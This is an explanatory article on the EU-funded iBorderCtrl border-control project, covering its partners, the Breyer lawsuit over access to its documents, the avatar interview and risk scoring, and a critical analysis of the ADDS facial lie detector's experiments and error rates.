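# The iBorderCtrl project and its border pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece

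## Who ran the project, who paid, and which of its documents can be read

iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, was a European research project that built a system for checking travellers at the EU's land borders and tried it out in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. It ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019. The system combined document and biometric checks with a lie detector: before the journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software would assess from the movements of their faces whether they were telling the truth. The lie detector made the project controversial, and the controversy led to a court case over its documents.

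Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, funded the project under its "Secure societies" heading, through a call for border security projects (H2020-BES-2014-2015). The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages research grants for the European Commission, concluded the grant agreement on 19 April 2016, according to the EU General Court's 2021 judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)*. *iBorderCtrl*, a profile of the project by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, gives the budget as €4,501,877.50, all of it from the EU. The companies in the consortium did not have to match the grant.

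The original proposal called the system iCROSS, and the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, still uses that name. The stated objective was "faster thorough border control for third country nationals", meaning citizens of neither an EU nor a Schengen state. More thorough checks usually take longer. The consortium hoped to avoid this by moving much of the checking online before travel, so that officers at the crossing could deal briefly with low-risk travellers and spend their time on the others. REA told the court that the project only tested technologies in controlled scenarios and did not aim to produce a working system with real customers, but this fits poorly with some of the consortium's own papers.

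The proposal also presented iCROSS as an aid to the Entry/Exit System (EES), which was then only a plan. EES replaces passport stamps with a database that records each entry and exit of non-EU visitors on short stays, along with their facial image, fingerprints and travel document data. The 29 countries that use it began on 12 October 2025 and completed the rollout on 10 April 2026 (Gov.pl, *Full implementation of the Entry/Exit System across Europe*, 2026). *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026) cites a Commission figure of more than 45 million recorded crossings by the end of March.

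ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, has not started. It will require visitors who need no visa, such as Britons and Americans, to obtain a €20 permit before they travel. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the system again in August 2026. In mid-October, *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported that the system had no launch date and was unlikely to begin that year. Neither EES nor ETIAS includes a lie detector, but the consortium still counted iBorderCtrl's overlap with them as an asset, writing in a progress report quoted by AlgorithmWatch that iBorderCtrl "already implements many of the features planned" for both.

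### The partners

European Dynamics, a software company in Luxembourg, coordinated the project. Manchester Metropolitan University supplied the lie detection. Patrick Breyer, who later sued for the project's documents, points out in *iBorderCtrl* that the university's researchers had patented an earlier detector, Silent Talker, and were selling it through a company of the same name. Stremble Ventures, a Cypriot firm, worked on the avatar. BioSec, a Hungarian biometrics company, probably worked on the palm-vein scanning, one of the system's identity checks, since it sells palm-vein readers. Leibniz University Hannover handled law and ethics.

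Four more partners did technical work: the Institute of Communication and Computer Systems in Athens, the Polish firms ITTI and JAS Technologie, and the Spanish company Everis Aeroespacial y Defensa. The end users were the Hungarian police, the Latvian State Border Guard, KEMEA (a Greek state centre for security studies) and the Greek railway operator TrainOSE (now Hellenic Train). They were to say what border staff needed and try out the system.

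That makes 13 partners, the number the project gave. AlgorithmWatch names 14, including the coordinator, because it adds the headquarters of the Polish border guard. The project's closing summary mentions only Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers as end users, and no pilot took place in Poland, so the Polish service seems to have had little or no part in the work, whatever its formal status.

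### What the consortium published

An EU-funded project must submit numbered reports, called deliverables, to the agency that pays for it. In the grant agreement, the partners and the agency settle which deliverables will be public. For iBorderCtrl, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System* lists five public deliverables: two flyers, the project's website and two yearly reports on communication. None of them is a technical specification, an ethics assessment or a test report.

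The same page lists nine publications, five of them on law and data protection. One describes a way of simulating signals for satellite links above 10 GHz, which has no obvious connection to border checks. Only one title mentions deception detection. Anyone who wanted to know what the partners had told their funder about the lie detector, its errors or its legality had to request the unpublished deliverables.

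### The lawsuit

On 5 November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German civil liberties activist who entered the European Parliament for the Pirate Party the following year, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency (REA) for the papers on the project's approval and those the partners had written during it. He relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU bodies. REA's final decision, in January 2019, dealt with 15 deliverables. One was already public, the agency released three with passages blacked out, and it refused the other 11 entirely. It did not address the approval papers. Breyer sued in March 2019, and the General Court ruled on 15 December 2021 (case T-158/19).

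| Deliverable | Subject | REA, January 2019 | General Court, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1.1 | Ethics adviser's first report | No access | Partial access due |
| D1.2 | Ethics of profiling and the risk of stigmatising people | No access | Partial access due |
| D1.3 | Ethics adviser's CV and letter of acceptance | No access | Total refusal annulled |
| D2.1 | Analysis of requirements | No access | Partial access due |
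| D2.2 | System architecture and components | No access | Partial access due |
| D2.3 | Legal and ethical review | No access | Partial access due |
| D3.1 | Devices for collecting data | Partial access | Wider access due |
| D7.3, D7.8 | Dissemination and communication plans | Partial access | Wider access due |
| D7.6 | Yearly communication report | Already public | Not in dispute |
| D8.1 | Quality management plan | No access | Refusal upheld |
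| D8.3, D8.4, D8.5, D8.7 | Progress reports after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months | No access | Refusal upheld |

Under the regulation, an agency must refuse access where disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. REA argued that the deliverables contained the partners' know-how and strategies. It said competitors could copy their methods or anticipate their weak points in a tender, investors might stay away, and reputations could suffer. Breyer replied that the results of publicly funded research should benefit everyone, including competitors, that an ethics review is not a trade secret, and that nobody should buy security technology that outsiders have been unable to test.

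REA also relied on the grant agreement, which required the parties to keep material marked confidential secret during the project and for four years afterwards, until the end of August 2023. According to the English summary of the case by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU courts had not previously ruled on how that duty fits with the public's right of access. The judges held that a confidentiality mark indicates that the contents may be sensitive but does not by itself justify a refusal, so the agency still has to examine each document.

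The judges then read the unredacted versions. They accepted that the partners, including the universities, had commercial interests to protect, because the Horizon 2020 rules give participants ownership of their results and allow them to exploit these commercially. But they found that REA had been wrong to withhold parts of most of the documents: descriptions of EU border policy, summaries of the law, surveys of products already on the market and general discussion of the ethics of automated lie detection, all of which would be much the same for any such project. REA could keep secret whatever concerned the design of iBorderCtrl in particular.

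D1.2 analyses the lie detector's false positives (truthful people marked as deceptive) and false negatives (liars it passes). It also describes the risks the partners saw and their safeguards against them. The EU General Court treated this material as project-specific know-how, so the public gained a right to the general background on ethics but not to the partners' assessment of their own system's errors.

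After reading the files, the judges rejected some of REA's reasons for withholding material. The agency had said it withheld D1.3 because it contained ethical assessments of the technology, but the document contained the adviser's CV and acceptance letter. REA had described the hidden parts of D3.1 as an account of the techniques used in the project, but much of the text surveyed what was available on the market. The judges also rejected the idea that admitting to ethical concerns would in itself damage the partners' reputation, since anyone could see from the project's public aims that it raised such concerns.

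REA also erred by not addressing the request for the approval papers. The ruling obliged the agency to decide on that part of the request, but not to release anything. The papers matter because the Commission said in 2019 that independent experts had reviewed the proposal and confirmed its scientific assumptions, including the statistical significance of the lie detector's results. Patrick Breyer reports that the EU has refused to release that evaluation. He also says REA argued in court that a project's methods need not be scientifically recognised to qualify for EU funding.

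The judges rejected Breyer's public interest argument. They agreed that people have an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and whether public money should pay for it. But they thought the Horizon 2020 rules already served that interest by requiring participants to disseminate their results, which could form the basis for a debate. They added that the project was still research and that Breyer had not claimed it violated the rights of the people who took part in the pilots. According to Breyer, REA's lawyer had gone further at the hearing and said that "Democratic control of research funding is not necessary".

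The argument depends on the results being published. The judges were reviewing a decision from January 2019, when the project had months to run, and they could reasonably expect more to be published. Only a short summary on CORDIS and a handful of papers followed. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still had no access to the deliverables that describe the pilots and their results.

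While the case was pending, Breyer uncovered the blacked-out passages of D7.3, which include plans to promote changes in the law, and put the full text on his website. The judges said this did not affect his right to a ruling, but they criticised him for not waiting and made him pay the extra costs the publication had caused. REA had to pay its own remaining costs and half of his.

Breyer appealed in February 2022, on the public interest alone. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (case C-135/22 P), though it found fault with the General Court's reasoning. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, identifies two errors. The General Court had counted it in REA's favour that EU institutions and member states can ask to see a project's results, but those bodies must keep what they receive confidential, so their access is no substitute for the public's. It had also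 cited the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that this duty does not prove compliance and cannot rule out a public interest in checking. The outcome stood because neither passage was essential to the judgment. The Court accepted that EU funding for a new technology can create a genuine public interest in access, but held that this general ground did not outweigh the partners' commercial interests.

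### What came out

After the 2021 judgment, REA released documents that Breyer put online in September 2023 with a press release, *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. AlgorithmWatch counts about 45 documents, most of them heavily redacted. Almost every page of D1.2 is blacked out. Its legible headings include the ethical implications of false positives, the profiling of travellers and the proposed risk thresholds, but the text beneath them has been removed.

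AlgorithmWatch later sent REA an identical request and received more than Breyer had, including redacted copies of the quality plan and all four progress reports, which the General Court had allowed the agency to withhold in full. This may be partly because the four-year confidentiality period had ended. AlgorithmWatch also obtained D4.1 and D4.2, which concern the software platform and were not among the 15 deliverables in the lawsuit. D4.1 is the most informative of the new releases because its technical description of the system is almost fully legible. Less of the progress reports' material on ethics is legible. In D8.4, the annual report for the first year, REA left a generic introduction to the section on ethical monitoring and blacked out the pages that follow.

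## What a traveller would do before and at the border

iBorderCtrl divided a border check into two stages, one at home and one at the crossing. Suppose that a Turkish woman who lives in Belgrade, the capital of Serbia, plans to drive to Budapest. She needs a visa, and she will enter the EU at a Hungarian road crossing. The consortium described the procedure for someone like her in articles and deliverables, mostly before the pilots and often in the future tense, so these texts show what the partners meant to build. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's closing summary, reports that border officers evaluated the complete system and its components, but it gives no figures for any of them.

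### Registration at home

The traveller starts in the Traveller User Application on a phone, tablet or computer. According to the passages of D4.1 that AlgorithmWatch quotes, she gives her consent, enters her personal details and those of her car, and uploads her passport, her visa and travel papers such as a hotel booking. *Avatar interviews and portable scanners to speed up border crossings* (Bilby, 2017) also lists proof of funds for her stay. At this stage she also receives information about her rights and the travel procedure, along with warnings meant to discourage illegal activity.

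The original proposal presented the scheme as voluntary. In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) write that each traveller who pre-registers "will be required" to take the interview, subject to informed consent. Travellers could therefore stay out of the scheme, but apparently could not register their documents online and skip the lie detector. The researchers do not say how guards would treat someone who declined. If refusing meant a much longer wait, many travellers would feel they had little choice.

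The traveller's entries go into the iBorderCtrl database, and no officer sees them until she arrives at the border. If she mistypes her passport number, the error could later cause a mismatch with the real passport or prevent the system from finding a record in a police database.

### The interview with the avatar

The traveller then has a webcam interview lasting a few minutes. An animated guard asks the questions, wearing a uniform "to convey an air of authority", according to O'Shea and colleagues. The software matches the avatar to her gender and language. A project text quoted by AlgorithmWatch also lists ethnicity, which the closing summary omits. *AI-controlled checks to boost security and speed up traffic at EU borders* (2019), a CORDIS news item, says the matching is meant to improve accuracy. But O'Shea and colleagues cite research in which people deceived less when they thought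 the avatar looked like them. Matching might therefore make travellers more honest, but this research doesn't show that it helps software detect the lies they still tell.

The questions cover things such as the traveller's identity, the purpose of her trip, how long she will stay and what is in her luggage. To prepare them, the researchers drew on questions from the Hungarian police, the Latvian and Polish border guards and TrainOSE.

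ADDS receives the video of her answers and an encrypted record of her and her trip. It uses the movements of her face to compute a score and a label (truthful, deceptive or unknown) for each answer, and then for the whole interview. The scores and labels go into a database. The design has no guard watching the interview as it happens.

In the final version, ADDS would also use its score for each answer to decide how the avatar behaves when asking the next question. A legal paper from the project, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of an avatar that acts sceptical when an answer seems incorrect. The software would also choose which questions to ask. If ADDS wrongly scored a traveller's first answer as deceptive, the avatar would act sceptical and she might grow tense. ADDS would then score her tense face, which could lead to more errors.

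In O'Shea and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a still picture of a male guard with a neutral expression and heard synthesised speech, while a human operator moved the interview from one question to the next. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of how people react to a suspicious avatar.

The interview also provides the first identity check, in which the Face Matching Tool (FMT) compares an image from the interview with the passport photo she uploaded. Anastasia Garbi of European Dynamics told Bilby that images of a face reacting to questions are very difficult to copy, whereas a fingerprint is easy to imitate. Software that swaps faces in live video has since weakened that argument.

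### Police databases and Twitter

While the traveller deals with the avatar, another module searches external sources for information about her. The consortium called it External Legacy and Social Interfaces (ELSI), where "legacy" meant existing government databases. One is the Schengen Information System (SIS), in which police and border forces enter alerts about wanted or missing people, entry bans and stolen documents. Another is the Visa Information System (VIS), which holds visa applications with the applicant's photograph and fingerprints. EES was to be a third.

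The proposal said the system would compare pre-registration data with sources such as SIS. The closing summary describes the architecture only as "capable" of integration with SIS, VIS and EES, and lists integration among the key factors for further development and sale. This suggests, but does not prove, that the project ended without a working connection to the live databases.

ELSI would also collect data from Twitter through the company's API, if the traveller consented. AlgorithmWatch's account of D4.1 does not explain what the analysis would look for, how a post could change someone's risk score, or what would happen to a traveller with no account. *AI-controlled checks to boost security and speed up traffic at EU borders* describes the purpose only as cross-checking travellers' information. If the software misread a joke, the error could enter the risk assessment before any guard had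 seen the post. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critical study of the project, places such technologies in a growing risk assessment industry "organised around a logic of data accumulation". Collecting Twitter data fits that description, since a guard at a Schengen border does not normally need to know what a visitor has posted.

RBAT then combines the interview result with the rest of the pre-registration data into a first risk score. Once the traveller has completed every step, the application sends her a QR code. The quoted passages of D4.1 describe how the guard can retrieve the score but mention no way for the traveller to do so.

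### At the crossing

At the Hungarian border she hands over the QR code. The officer uses the Border Guard User Application, either on a computer in the booth or on a portable unit, which the consortium intended for places such as trains and buses. The code brings up everything from the pre-registration. The officer can also retrieve the risk score and see how the software has classed her before asking any questions.

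The project's descriptions differ on what happens next. In Garbi's 2017 version, low-risk travellers scan their passports and are cleared to cross automatically, while high-risk travellers go through advanced document scanners and biometric checks. In the 2019 CORDIS news item, low-risk travellers have their documents briefly re-evaluated, and biometric checks verify identity, apparently for everyone. Under the 2017 design, a traveller whose lie ADDS missed at home could also avoid most of the checks at the border.

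The full set of checks had five parts. The iBorderCtrl Consortium's *D7.3 Dissemination and communication plan* (2017) names the modules, but fingerprints and palm veins were both part of a general biometric module.

| Check | What the officer captures | What the system looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Document Authenticity Analytics Tool (DAAT) | Scan of the passport and visa | Whether the documents are valid and genuine |
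| Face Matching Tool (FMT) | Live picture from a body-mounted camera | A match with the passport photo or the image on its chip, and then with the result from home |
| Fingerprints | Scan on the readers already at the crossing | A match with the prints on the passport chip or in the visa record |
| Palm veins | Near-infrared scan of the hand | A match with an earlier scan, and signs that the hand is alive |
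| Hidden Human Detection (HHD) | Radar scan of the vehicle | A person concealed inside |

The officer performs the scans, and the results go to RBAT for a second risk score.

The consortium wanted palm veins to be the main means of identification, with the face as a supplement and fingerprints kept because existing rules required them. *Do Europe's borders need multi-faceted biometric protection* (Crockett, O'Shea and colleagues, 2017) bases this choice on interviews with border staff in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but does not give the number of people interviewed. Staff reported that fingerprint readers work poorly in cold weather, and some worried that dirty hands would interfere with the palm scanner or that a new beard would confuse face matching. The article gives one second as the time for a palm scan and calls the data "impossible to counterfeit", but reports no test of either claim.

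It also leaves out where the first palm scan would come from. A passport contains no vein pattern, and an ordinary webcam cannot record one. On the woman's first trip, a palm scan could at most create a record for later visits, so she would have to be identified by her face and fingerprints.

An officer can correct some errors easily. If the software fails to match her face because she now wears glasses, the officer can compare her with the photo. If the radar indicates that someone is hiding in the car, the officer can open the boot, although after a false all-clear the officer might not look. A deception score is much harder to check. The officer did not conduct the interview, and the score does not show what she might have lied about. The officer could question her again, but by then she might well be nervous because she has been sent for extra checks.

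The original proposal also included automated lie detection during the officer's interview. The later papers by Crockett and O'Shea describe ADDS only as part of the online stage, so the consortium seems to have dropped this idea.

Garbi said that when the system produced its new overall risk factor, it would be "up to an agent to accept it or not". *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) explains that a guard must verify the result from ADDS because the EU's Law Enforcement Directive restricts automated decisions. But the guard had less freedom than this suggests, because before the woman met a human being, software had already chosen her interview questions and set how thoroughly the guard should check her. A guard under pressure to keep the queue moving would also have little reason to overrule a low score.

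### How RBAT combined the results

According to the closing summary, RBAT used multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for combining measurements that have no common unit. Typically, an analyst chooses the criteria, converts each result to the same scale and decides how much each should count. The method combines them, and thresholds sort people into classes such as low and high risk. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

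R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

R is the total risk, each s is the result of one check, and each w is that check's weight. The weights add up to 1. The public does not know whether RBAT used this version or a more complicated one. REA blacked out the proposed risk indicators and thresholds in D1.2, and Patrick Breyer lists the details of RBAT and BCAT in D2.2 among the information still withheld.

The numbers in the following example are therefore invented. Each check gives a result from 0 (no concern) to 100, and a total of 30 or more puts the traveller in the high-risk group. The woman's interview result is 10 in one case and 90 in the other, while her other results stay the same.

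| Check at home | Weight | Result | Points after a good interview | Points after a bad interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar interview | 0.30 | 10 or 90 | 3 | 27 |
| Uploaded documents | 0.20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Face match | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Databases and Twitter | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip details | 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **11** | **35** |

The bad interview alone moves her from low to high risk. If the interview's weight were halved to 0.15 and the other weights raised in proportion, her total would be about 23 and she would stay in the low-risk group. Whether one bad interview could change how guards treated a traveller thus depended on the weights and thresholds.

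George Boultadakis of European Dynamics, the project's coordinator, rejected the idea that the lie detector decided the outcome. In Courthouse News' *EU Tests AI Lie Detection at Border Crossings*, he calls the system safe because it relies not on "one analysis but on the correlated risks from various analyses". He has a point, since low risk scores on other checks reduce the total, and a low score at the border can offset a high one from before the trip. If the border checks counted for half of the final total and all scored 0, the woman's 35 would fall to 17.5. She would have lost some time and given more biometric data, but she would no longer count as high risk.

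The defence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the other checks mostly test other things. A genuine passport and a matching face show who she is, but not whether she told the truth about her trip. They can reduce the effect of a false ADDS result but cannot correct it. Most travellers also have genuine documents and no police record, so their results on these checks would hardly differ. Their interview scores would differ, and could therefore determine which travellers guards checked more closely, even if the interview had a fairly modest weight.

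Using several analyses also protects against error only if they do not all go wrong for the same reason. The first face match and ADDS both depend on images from the same webcam session, so a dim room could distort both results. If the dim lighting raised the woman's face-match result from 20 to 70 in the example, her total would rise from 35 to 45. The officer might reasonably take the two warning signs as confirming each other, even though bad lighting caused both. To support his argument, Boultadakis would have needed to show how much the interview counted and how often the modules failed together.

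### What the system would learn from each crossing

After the woman has crossed, her data would go to the Border Control Analytics Tool (BCAT). This module uses statistics and machine learning to look for patterns in the combined records of all travellers, and RBAT can use the results. According to the closing summary, BCAT allowed the system to "adapt quickly to new situations" and to evaluate each module's performance. Border managers would have their own application, with historical data and forecasts of traffic and risk for the coming days, to help them plan staffing.

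Guards find more smugglers in the groups they search more. Two groups of 1,000 travellers might each include ten smugglers. If guards searched half of the first group because RBAT marked it as risky, and one in twenty of the second, they would catch an average of five smugglers in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The records would make the first group look ten times as dangerous, although both had the same number of smugglers. If BCAT passed that pattern to RBAT without correcting for the number of searches, the first group would receive higher scores and guards would search it even more. A manager who relied on the forecasts might also send extra staff to the crossings that this group used.

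A border check also seldom reveals whether a traveller has lied. If an officer lets the woman through after a bad interview, that does not prove she was honest. If ADDS passes a liar and the officer finds nothing, the traveller will look harmless in the records and the score will look correct. To learn from such cases, BCAT would need independent evidence of who had lied, and the closing summary does not say where it would get any.

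## How the deception detector scored an interview, and how it was tested

ADDS, the module that scored the avatar interview, was adapted from Silent Talker, which Janet Rothwell developed as a doctoral student at Manchester Metropolitan University in the early 2000s. She trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself until its outputs match labelled examples, on a few dozen clips of people answering the same questions honestly and dishonestly.

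Reports of its accuracy differ. O'Shea and colleagues give 74% to 87% for the early experiments, depending on the conditions, while Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, give 63% to 70% for the 2006 study that introduced the system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), accuracy never passed 80% while Rothwell worked on the system. She told the magazine that it failed altogether on people who wore glasses, and that all the interviews concerned a staged theft and took place under the same lighting.

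### From video frames to a verdict

ADDS processed the video of an interview in five steps:

1. Object locators, which are small neural networks, find the head, the left eye, the right eye and other objects in each frame.
2. Pattern detectors record the state of each object. One gives a 1 if the left eye is closed and a 0 if not, and another does the same for half closed. If both give 0, the eye counts as open.
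3. A channel coder follows each of these states over time. ADDS had 38 channels.
4. A group channel coder summarises one second of video (30 frames) as a list of 38 numbers. This second is called a slot, and it is valid only if the software has found the face and both eyes.
5. The deception classifier, another neural network, turns the 38 numbers into a single value between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

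Most channels tracked something an observer could identify, such as a blink, a glance to the left, a turn of the head or a reddening face. *The politics of deceptive borders*, by Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik of Cardiff University, reports that the person's gender was also one of the 38 inputs. The score did not use the words of the answer or the sound of the voice.

The score for a question is the average over its valid slots:

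D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Each d is the network's value for one slot, and n is the number of valid slots. An answer counts as truthful if D is −0.05 or lower and as deceptive if D is +0.05 or higher. Anything in between is unknown, as is an answer without a single valid slot. In this invented example, the two versions of an answer differ only in the last slot:

| Slot | First version | Second version |
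|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Average** | **+0.06** | **−0.06** |
| **Verdict** | **Deceptive** | **Truthful** |

Real answers had many more slots. The project's experiment produced 86,586 slots from 448 clips, or about 193 per clip, so one slot could change an average answer's score by only about 0.01. But the slots overlap because the one-second window slides along the video, so a single glance to the side affects many of them. The band for unknown answers also covers only a twentieth of the scale, so an answer that scores +0.05 gets the same label as one that scores +0.9.

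O'Shea and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, using data from the same experiment, and planned to adjust them after the first runs of the pilot. They do not explain how ADDS combined the answers into its verdict on the whole interview.

### The suitcase experiment

The researchers tested the detector on 32 volunteers, although their abstract gives the number as 30. Fifteen played truthful travellers and 17 played deceptive ones. Everyone packed a suitcase with clothes, toiletries and a boxed bottle of perfume. The truthful volunteers kept their own identities and answered questions about a real friend or relative.

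The deceptive volunteers received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. A member of the team then put a prohibited item in the perfume box. To vary the tension, the team used a test tube with a simulated biological agent, soap powder as imitation drugs, or seeds. Some volunteers with the test tube also watched a video about turning such agents into weapons.

All the volunteers then sat in front of a webcam and answered 13 questions from the still avatar, which a hidden operator controlled. The questions ranged from "What is your family name?" to whether opening the case would confirm their answers.

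Unlike the truthful volunteers, the deceptive ones had just learned a biography and were acting a part, so the network may have picked up signs of someone recalling a script. A truthful traveller trying to remember the name of her hotel might show the same signs. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also point out that the deceptive volunteers gave some true answers, for example when asked about the posters of prohibited items, which they had really seen. The researchers seem to have labelled the video by each volunteer's role, in which case some of their examples of lying showed people telling the truth.

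### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

O'Shea and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. In the first test, they divided the slots into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and rotated the parts ten times. The best network correctly labelled 96.55% of the truthful test slots and 96.78% of the deceptive ones. In the second test, they trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive, repeating this for nine randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for the truthful volunteers and 73.66% for the deceptive ones.

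Only the second test resembles a border, where the software would judge people who weren't in its training data. In the first, slots from the same interview ended up in both the training and the test data. Because each volunteer played one role throughout, the network could succeed by learning personal habits. If a man who blinked a lot had played a liar, the network could label his other slots deceptive from his blinking alone. The overlap between slots made this even easier, since many test slots were almost copies of training slots. The researchers had expected the drop because, they explained, the network in the first test had already learned something about the psychology of the people it was judging.

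The results for the nine pairs varied enormously:

| Pair | Truthful volunteer | Accuracy | Deceptive volunteer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
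| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |

If the 18 results are independent, their average of 74.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 89%. The network probably did better than chance on people like these volunteers, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. For the deceptive volunteers alone, the interval includes 50%. The researchers set out to test whether accuracy was statistically greater than chance but reported no significance test.

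Gender may also have distorted the results. Seven of the ten women in the experiment played liars, compared with ten of the 22 men, so a network with access to a person's gender could gain accuracy by classifying women as deceptive more often. The table is consistent with this, as the deceptive women average 87% and the deceptive men 57%, while the only truthful woman has the worst result in her group. However, the table covers only six women, which is far too few to be sure.

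Crockett, O'Shea and Khan returned to the question in *Automated deception detection of males and females from non-verbal facial micro-gestures* (2020), using 86,584 slots, apparently from the same volunteers. They found that classifiers trained on both sexes did worse for both men and women than classifiers trained on one sex. Apart from the effect of how often each sex appeared in the data, they saw no striking disadvantage for either.

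O'Shea and colleagues also acknowledged that they had too little training data, that the groups were unbalanced in gender and ethnicity, and that they had neither cleaned the data nor tuned the networks. They expected accuracy on new people to improve with more participants.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik doubt that the 86,586 slots make up for the small number of people, because slots from the same person resemble each other. They argue that 30 training subjects are very few for 38 inputs, and that the network probably overfitted, meaning that it learned patterns peculiar to its training examples. The best network had 20 neurons between its inputs and its output, which implies about 800 adjustable weights.

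### How many flagged travellers would be liars

Even if the accuracy of about 75% held at a real border, most of the people ADDS flagged could be honest. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik show this with a calculation for 1,000 travellers, of whom they assume that 50 lie. ADDS would flag 73.66% of the liars, or about 37 people, and miss the other 13. It would also flag 24.45% of the 950 truthful travellers, or about 232 people. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged traveller has lied:

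P(lie | flag) = (0.7366 × 0.05) / (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137

If 5% of travellers lied, about one flag in seven would be right. That proportion depends heavily on how many travellers lie, and the project's public documents contain no estimate of this. If one traveller in 1,000 lied, 0.3% of flags would be right. About a quarter of all travellers would have to lie for half the flags to be right. A guard would also learn little from a verdict of "truthful". At the 5% rate, it would raise the probability that a traveller was honest from 95% to 98.2%.

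The calculation treats 73.66% and 75.55% as the shares of people whom ADDS classifies correctly, but O'Shea and colleagues do not state what their percentages count, and they may be shares of answers. The 38% in the table could be five answers out of 13, and the 10% could be one out of ten if three answers were scored as unknown. If the percentages are shares of answers, the number of honest travellers flagged would depend on how ADDS turned 13 answers into a verdict on the interview.

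Assume, for illustration, that each truthful answer independently had a 24.45% chance of being labelled deceptive. ADDS would then flag 97% of truthful travellers if one deceptive label were enough for a flag, and about 2% if a majority were needed. These figures don't predict actual rates, because errors in the experiment clustered in certain people rather than occurring independently. The 232 honest travellers in the calculation illustrate the problem and are not a measured error rate.

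A flag would have led to further checks, not to an automatic refusal. It may also have counted for little in the prototype's overall risk score. *Deception in the Eyes of Deceiver*, a later study by Khan, Crockett and other members of the team, states that tools at an early stage of development had little impact on that score, and that the system left out results based on poor data. It does not state how much weight ADDS carried.

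### Can a face give away a lie?

For decades, psychologists have looked for a reliable outward sign of lying without finding one. The developers, O'Shea and colleagues, write that no single feature, including averted gaze, is a good indicator, and that only combinations of many features over time can separate lies from truth. Silent Talker was supposed to learn these combinations from examples, so it would not matter whether a psychologist was right about a particular gesture. "We don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one," O'Shea told MIT Technology Review.

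The developers still relied on the psychological assumption that lying causes stress, mental effort, attempts to control one's behaviour or pleasure at fooling someone, and that these states change how a person moves. Honest people also feel stress and have to think hard, especially in front of a border guard. The psychologist Ewout Meijer told the magazine that software might read faces better than people do and still be unable to infer deception from them. The company behind Silent Talker called such criticism "not relevant".

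The University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024) summarises a similar objection by the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer. They argue that AI lie detection requires a cue, or a combination of cues, that is unique to deception. Research has not found one, and no theory convincingly predicts one. Because the objection covers combinations of cues as well as single cues, it applies to the developers' main argument. Suchotzki and Gamer do not rule out that the technology could work, but they want developers to validate it on large, independent data sets. They would also confine its use to highly controlled situations, such as questioning a suspect about a specific crime, because in mass screening too many other things can explain a person's behaviour.

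Khan and colleagues reply that the psychological evidence mostly concerns how well people detect deception, whereas their software classifies individuals by many small movements at once. They are right that people's failure to spot a pattern does not prove that none exists. But one of the reviews they discuss examined 158 possible cues directly and found the verbal and vocal ones more useful than the visual ones, which were the only kind ADDS used.

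ADDS recorded simple events such as an eye closing, rather than brief displays of emotion, so some objections to it do not apply. For example, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that ADDS used 30 frames per second, while researchers usually film micro-expressions at 200 because these last only 1/25 to 1/5 of a second. The lower rate would be a serious flaw if ADDS had looked for micro-expressions.

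Minkin and Brandner argue that a disputed theory need not disqualify a lie detector if it is accurate enough. They think it would have to outperform trained staff, and they doubt that ADDS does. They compare its 74.6% accuracy with 54% for untrained people and 76.7% for a group of trained parole officers. The two-point gap between ADDS and the officers means little, since the officers judged different people in a different experiment. A sound theory would have helped predict whether results from a laboratory in Manchester hold for a tired driver at the Hungarian border. Without one, only tests under border conditions can show whether they do.

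### A larger experiment and newer detectors

Khan and colleagues repeated the role-play with 100 volunteers, half of them deceptive, and 12 questions. They trained three types of classifier on 80 people and tested them on the other 20, repeating this ten times. This time they did not use any person's video for both training and testing, explaining that random splits could inflate accuracy. The neural network classified 72% of slots correctly, and the other two types 77% to 78%.

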